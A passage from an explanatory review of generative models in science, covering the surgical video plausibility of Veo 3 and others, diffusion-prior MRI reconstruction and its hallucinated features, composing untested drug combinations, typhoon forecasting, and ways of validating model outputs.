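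Newer models still had the gap. For *Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), experts, mostly graduate students, rated 16 models on 150 prompts from many fields. Gemini Omni Flash led with 3.76 out of 5 for picture quality and 3.06 for scientific correctness. The open model MiniMax H3 almost matched its picture quality, with 3.64, but scored 1.54 for correctness. Making the prompts more concrete helped somewhat. When a language model rewrote them, HunyuanVideo-1.5's correctness score from an automatic judge rose from 1.45 to 2.20.

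### Videos of surgery

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?*, gave Veo 3 single frames from real operations and asked it to continue each one for eight seconds. Two surgeons rated the videos of keyhole operations on the uterus, and two neurosurgeons rated those of operations on the pituitary gland. The table shows the average scores for the uterus videos at three points in time, on a scale from 1 to 5.

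| What the surgeons rated | 1 second | 3 seconds | 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 3.72 | 3.69 | 3.56 |
| Use of instruments | 3.36 | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Response of the tissue | 3.06 | 2.06 | 1.64 |
| Purpose of the actions | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.61 |

The videos still looked convincing as the surgery in them became implausible. In the pituitary operations, the score for purpose fell to 1.13 after eight seconds. In one operation, the real surgeon applied glue to the membrane around the brain, but the generated surgeon wiped it with a cotton pad. A different action is not always a mistake, because a single frame may allow several reasonable next steps. But Veo 3 also showed an instrument that doesn't exist and a suction tool dragging a whole block of gel foam as if it were attached.

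Naming the surgical stage in the prompt did not clearly improve Veo 3's scores. The accident warnings that helped Wan-2.7 were more specific because they described what would probably happen next. Veo 3 may not have connected the name of a stage with its movements.

Models built for surgery seem to do better, although scores are hard to compare across studies because the raters and videos differ. Clinicians gave *SurgTransfer* (2026) 3.23 for the purpose of the actions, compared with 2.62 for an earlier model, AdaWorld. They still rated the appearance of its videos higher than the surgery shown in them. *Hierarchical Curriculum Learning for Surgical Video Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model trained on one type of robotic thyroid operation. Six clinicians gave it 4.33 for image quality, 3.50 for anatomy and 3.33 for clinical reliability. *Surgical Video Generation From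 Diffusion to World Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2024 to 2026, also found a persistent gap between image quality and clinical plausibility.

Teaching videos require correct technique as well as a believable scene. *REMEDY* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had five open models continue 900 real first frames of medical procedures, with prompts that described the required actions. A video passed only if it showed every essential step without a critical error. In chest compressions, for example, the hands had to touch the chest and the chest had to respond. MiniMax H3 did best, but only 28.25% of its videos passed. Its pass rate was 74% for physical examinations, 6.7% for stitching wounds and 5% for cardiopulmonary resuscitation. GPT-4o did most of the judging, so the exact figures are uncertain.

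Generated surgical videos can be useful even when they aren't good enough to teach from. *SAW* (2026) generated extra clips of rare surgical actions and used them to train software that recognises such actions. The software then did better on real test videos. Errors in the generated clips matter less for this use, because the test on real videos shows whether the clips helped.

### Reconstructing a scan from incomplete measurements

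An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. Measuring all of them takes time, so a scan can be much faster if the scanner skips some and software fills in the rest.

*Improving Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI With Data Filtering* (2025) describes the measurements as

y = A · x + z

where x is the image, A converts it into the frequencies that the scanner measures, and z is noise. If A skips some frequencies, many different images fit the same measurements y. A diffusion model trained on earlier scans can serve as a prior, which represents what such images usually look like. If the noise has variance σ², Bayes' rule gives the score for an image given the measurements:

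∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + Aᵀ(y − A · x)/σ²

The first term pulls the image towards typical scans, and the second pulls it towards the measurements. Aᵀ converts the mismatch in the measurements back into changes to the image. This formula holds for clean images, and practical methods approximate it at each step of denoising. Training the prior requires only images, so the same model can work with different choices of skipped frequencies.

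The approach can work well. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes an MRI method that makes the image agree with the measurements at every denoising step. The method compared favourably in accuracy with models trained on pairs of measurements and correct images, and with earlier methods that did not need such pairs.

The prior can also weaken a real abnormality. Suppose one value in the image is normally around 0, with a variance of 1 between patients. The scanner measures 6, with a noise variance of 1. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

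x̂ = (noise variance × prior mean + prior variance × measurement) / (noise variance + prior variance) = (1 × 0 + 1 × 6) / (1 + 1) = 3

If the patient's true value is 6, the reconstruction shows only half of the abnormality. The calculated uncertainty doesn't reveal this, because the variance of the estimate is 0.5 whatever the scanner measures. The method gives an estimate of 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the true value is more than four standard deviations away. A less noisy measurement or a prior that allowed for more variation between patients would bring the estimate closer. Reducing the noise variance to 0.1 would give an estimate of about 5.5, and raising the prior variance to 9 instead would give 5.4.

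The prior alone determines whatever the scanner didn't measure. Suppose the scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, which is 6. The true values are 6 and 0, a small bright spot. If the prior expects neighbouring pixels to be similar, the reconstruction will show 3 and 3, which fits the measurement perfectly but removes the spot. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes that such errors become more likely as scanners collect less data, and that features common among the training patients can appear in the image of a patient who doesn't have them.

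Researchers call these false or missing features hallucinations. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two cases from earlier studies, one in which the software added a fold to a patient's brain and another in which it removed the signs of a torn meniscus (knee cartilage). *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) names a mismatch between training and test data as a key contributor. For example, a model trained on many patients with liver lesions might add a lesion to a healthy liver.

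Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have measured how often such errors occur. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compared small patches of a restored image with the same patches of a full-quality scan. At each level of detail q, they calculated

FRC(q) = Σ f₁ · f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² · Σ|f₂|²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the frequency components of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all components at that level of detail. A value of 1 means that the patches agree completely, apart from overall contrast. Their method flags a patch if the agreement breaks down at too coarse a level of detail, with a threshold based on known false features.

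They applied it to a network that increases the resolution of CT scans fourfold. The network was a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator than a diffusion model. It was trained on scans from six patients, processed with a setting that produces smooth images. On smooth images of a new patient, they flagged 451 of about 12,000 patches (3.7%). On sharp images of the same patient, a type absent from the training data, they flagged 787 (6.5%). In one image, the network had turned a single loop of bowel into two.

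Unfamiliarity may explain only part of this increase. Kc and colleagues also tested a second network, which they describe as trained on sharp images. It also had more flagged patches on sharp images (7.5%) than on smooth ones (4.2%). If that description is correct, sharp images are harder to restore even for a network trained on them. All of these figures come from one test patient, and a flagged patch is only a possible error until an expert confirms it.

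A scan can also contain something new without measurably reducing accuracy. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) trained models on about 4,500 brain images labelled normal, then tested them on images with various abnormalities. They did essentially as well as models also trained on 2,500 abnormal images, whether the abnormalities were large or small. The normal images came from different scanners and settings, and this variety may have helped. A lesion may also consist of edges and textures that occur in healthy tissue, and the scanner measures part of it directly.

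The study measured accuracy with a structural similarity score. Kc and colleagues point out that such scores, when calculated over a whole image, do not reliably show whether small features like lesions survive. Equal average scores therefore don't guarantee that the models preserved every lesion. But the result shows that a model can reconstruct an abnormality without having trained on one, especially when the measurements contain enough evidence of it.

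### Predicting the effects of drugs nobody has combined

A laboratory with 100 drugs can photograph cells treated with each one, but there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, not counting different doses. A model that could predict what cells look like under an untested combination would save a lot of work. Soiffer and colleagues studied composition with this problem in mind, but they tested points in a plane and pictures of rooms, not cells.

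The formula for combining a couch and a table also applies to drugs under certain conditions. Suppose u is the size of a cell's nucleus and d is the brightness of a protein that depends on it. Drug A changes only the size of the nucleus, and drug B changes only how brightness depends on size. With p₀ for untreated cells, multiplying the two single-drug distributions and dividing by p₀ gives

[p_A(u) · p₀(d | u)] · [p₀(u) · p_B(d | u)] / [p₀(u) · p₀(d | u)] = p_A(u) · p_B(d | u)

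This is the distribution for both drugs together, and every part of it comes from experiments with one drug or none.

For example, untreated cells might have a nucleus of size 10 and a brightness of 20, twice the size. Drug A increases the size to 15, so the brightness rises to 30. Drug B makes the brightness three times the size, which is 30 for a nucleus of normal size. Together they give a size of 15 and a brightness of 45. Adding the two increases of 10 would give only 40, so the formula accounts for how the effects build on each other.

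This can go wrong in two ways. First, drug A might also block the enzyme that activates drug B, in which case the real brightness would be 30. Single-drug experiments could not reveal this, because drug B always worked in them. Second, even if the formula is right, few cells treated with one drug may be as bright as 45. The target would then lie outside the training support, where learned scores are less reliable.

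Expensive experiments make the second problem worse because they produce small datasets. Soiffer and colleagues repeated their test on points in a plane, varying the number of training examples. The table shows the distance between the target and the points generated without Feynman–Kac correction, so lower is better.

| Training examples | Target inside the training support | Target outside it |
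|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.354 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 0.558 |
| 10,000 | 0.075 | 0.395 |

Even with 10,000 examples, the model was less accurate outside the training support than it was inside with 100 examples, partly because the outside target is about three times as wide. Images in a drug study have far more dimensions than the data in this test, and cells under different drugs may have much in common, so researchers would have to measure the error on real combinations they left out of training.

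### Forecasting fluids and storms

A video model can also continue a sequence of weather images or the flow in a simulation. In *Teaching Video Diffusion Model with Latent Physical Phenomenon Knowledge*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve such predictions from Stable Video Diffusion. They trained a separate network to fill in hidden patches of fluid and typhoon images, then gave its internal features to the video model in place of a text prompt. They also fine-tuned a small part of the video model. They tested the model on four kinds of simulated flow and on satellite images of four typhoons, giving it only the opening frame to continue from.

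The table compares pixel errors in four of the tests, so lower is better.

| Scene | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water from a broken dam | 8.19 | 5.81 | 5.17 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 8.08 | 7.21 | 5.98 |
| Typhoon 202001 | 9.70 | 9.64 | 9.53 |
| Typhoon 202009 | 10.29 | 10.16 | 9.95 |

The extra features clearly helped with the simulated flows shown here. For all four typhoons, the pixel error fell by only about 2 to 3% compared with the original model, while the error in flow direction, which the researchers estimated from movement between frames, fell by 38 to 69%.

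Cao and colleagues call the added features physical knowledge, but the network that supplies them learned from still images. It could learn what a typhoon looks like, but nothing in the method makes the video follow any law of motion. The test was also fairly close to the training data, because nine of the ten clips of each flow or typhoon were used for fine-tuning and the tenth for testing. The results therefore show that the model can better continue a familiar kind of scene, but they do not show that it can forecast a storm stronger than any it has trained on.

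To test that, researchers would have to leave every storm above a certain strength out of training and then report the error for those storms separately, because an overall average could hide the failure. If 1% of storms are extreme and the error for them is ten times as large as for the others, the average error rises by only 9%.

Whether the model is generative also matters. If a storm is equally likely to reach winds of 40 or 60 metres per second, a model trained to minimise its squared error would forecast 50, which won't happen. A diffusion model can produce some forecasts of 40 and some of 60, which shows that the worse outcome is possible. If the first kind of model underestimates a record storm, averaging may be part of the reason, and a diffusion model might do better. But if no storm in the training data exceeded 60, all of the diffusion model's forecasts may still be too low for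 a storm that reaches 80.

### Design and other creative work

An illustrator often has no correct outcome to match, and may even want an impossible object. Errors in physics matter less here, but it can matter more when the model falls back on familiar forms. A designer who asks for an entirely new kind of chair may get an ordinary chair with an unusual surface, and could wrongly conclude that a more original design isn't possible.

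The experiments on new combinations suggest that a model will usually be better at putting familiar things in separate places, or changing a style, than at showing an unfamiliar relationship between parts. A sketch may help when a written description doesn't work, as a drawn dial did for some of the clocks. A chair can look stable in a picture and still fall over, so the designer also needs calculations or a prototype if the object has to work.

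### Testing models and checking their output

A random split between training and test data can make a model look more reliable than it is, because the training set may contain near-copies of the test cases. Researchers who want to use a model on new cases should hold out whole groups. For drug combinations, this means leaving out every image of a pair, and for some tests, every pair that contains a certain drug. For scans, it could mean leaving out a hospital, a type of scanner or a disease. Researchers should report the results for each group separately, alongside those of a simpler method, such as a conventional reconstruction.

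Changing one condition at a time is also useful. For example, a model that correctly shows an unpeeled orange floating in water may also show a peeled one floating, when it should sink. Researchers should use several random seeds for each condition to separate its effect from that of the starting noise.

With a reconstructed scan, software can calculate what the scanner would have measured if the image were correct and compare this with the real measurements. In the example with an estimate of 3 and a measurement of 6, the difference is three times the standard deviation of the noise, so this check would raise a warning. It would not catch the missing bright spot, because 3 and 3 add up to 6 just as 6 and 0 do. Only further measurements can show which of those two images is correct. Kc and colleagues' comparison of patches is more sensitive to small features, but it needs a full-quality scan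 as a reference, so it can test a method before doctors use it but cannot check each new patient's scan.

Conservation laws provide another check. When a dam breaks in a closed simulation, the amount of water should stay the same, so a video in which it shrinks by 8% is wrong. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, since water can keep its volume and still flow too slowly.

Predictions of untested experiments are best treated as hypotheses. If a laboratory can test only 50 of the 4,950 drug pairs, it could use a model to choose most of them and pick the rest at random. The model is useful if its choices succeed more often than the random ones. The random pairs may also reveal effects that the model would have missed.
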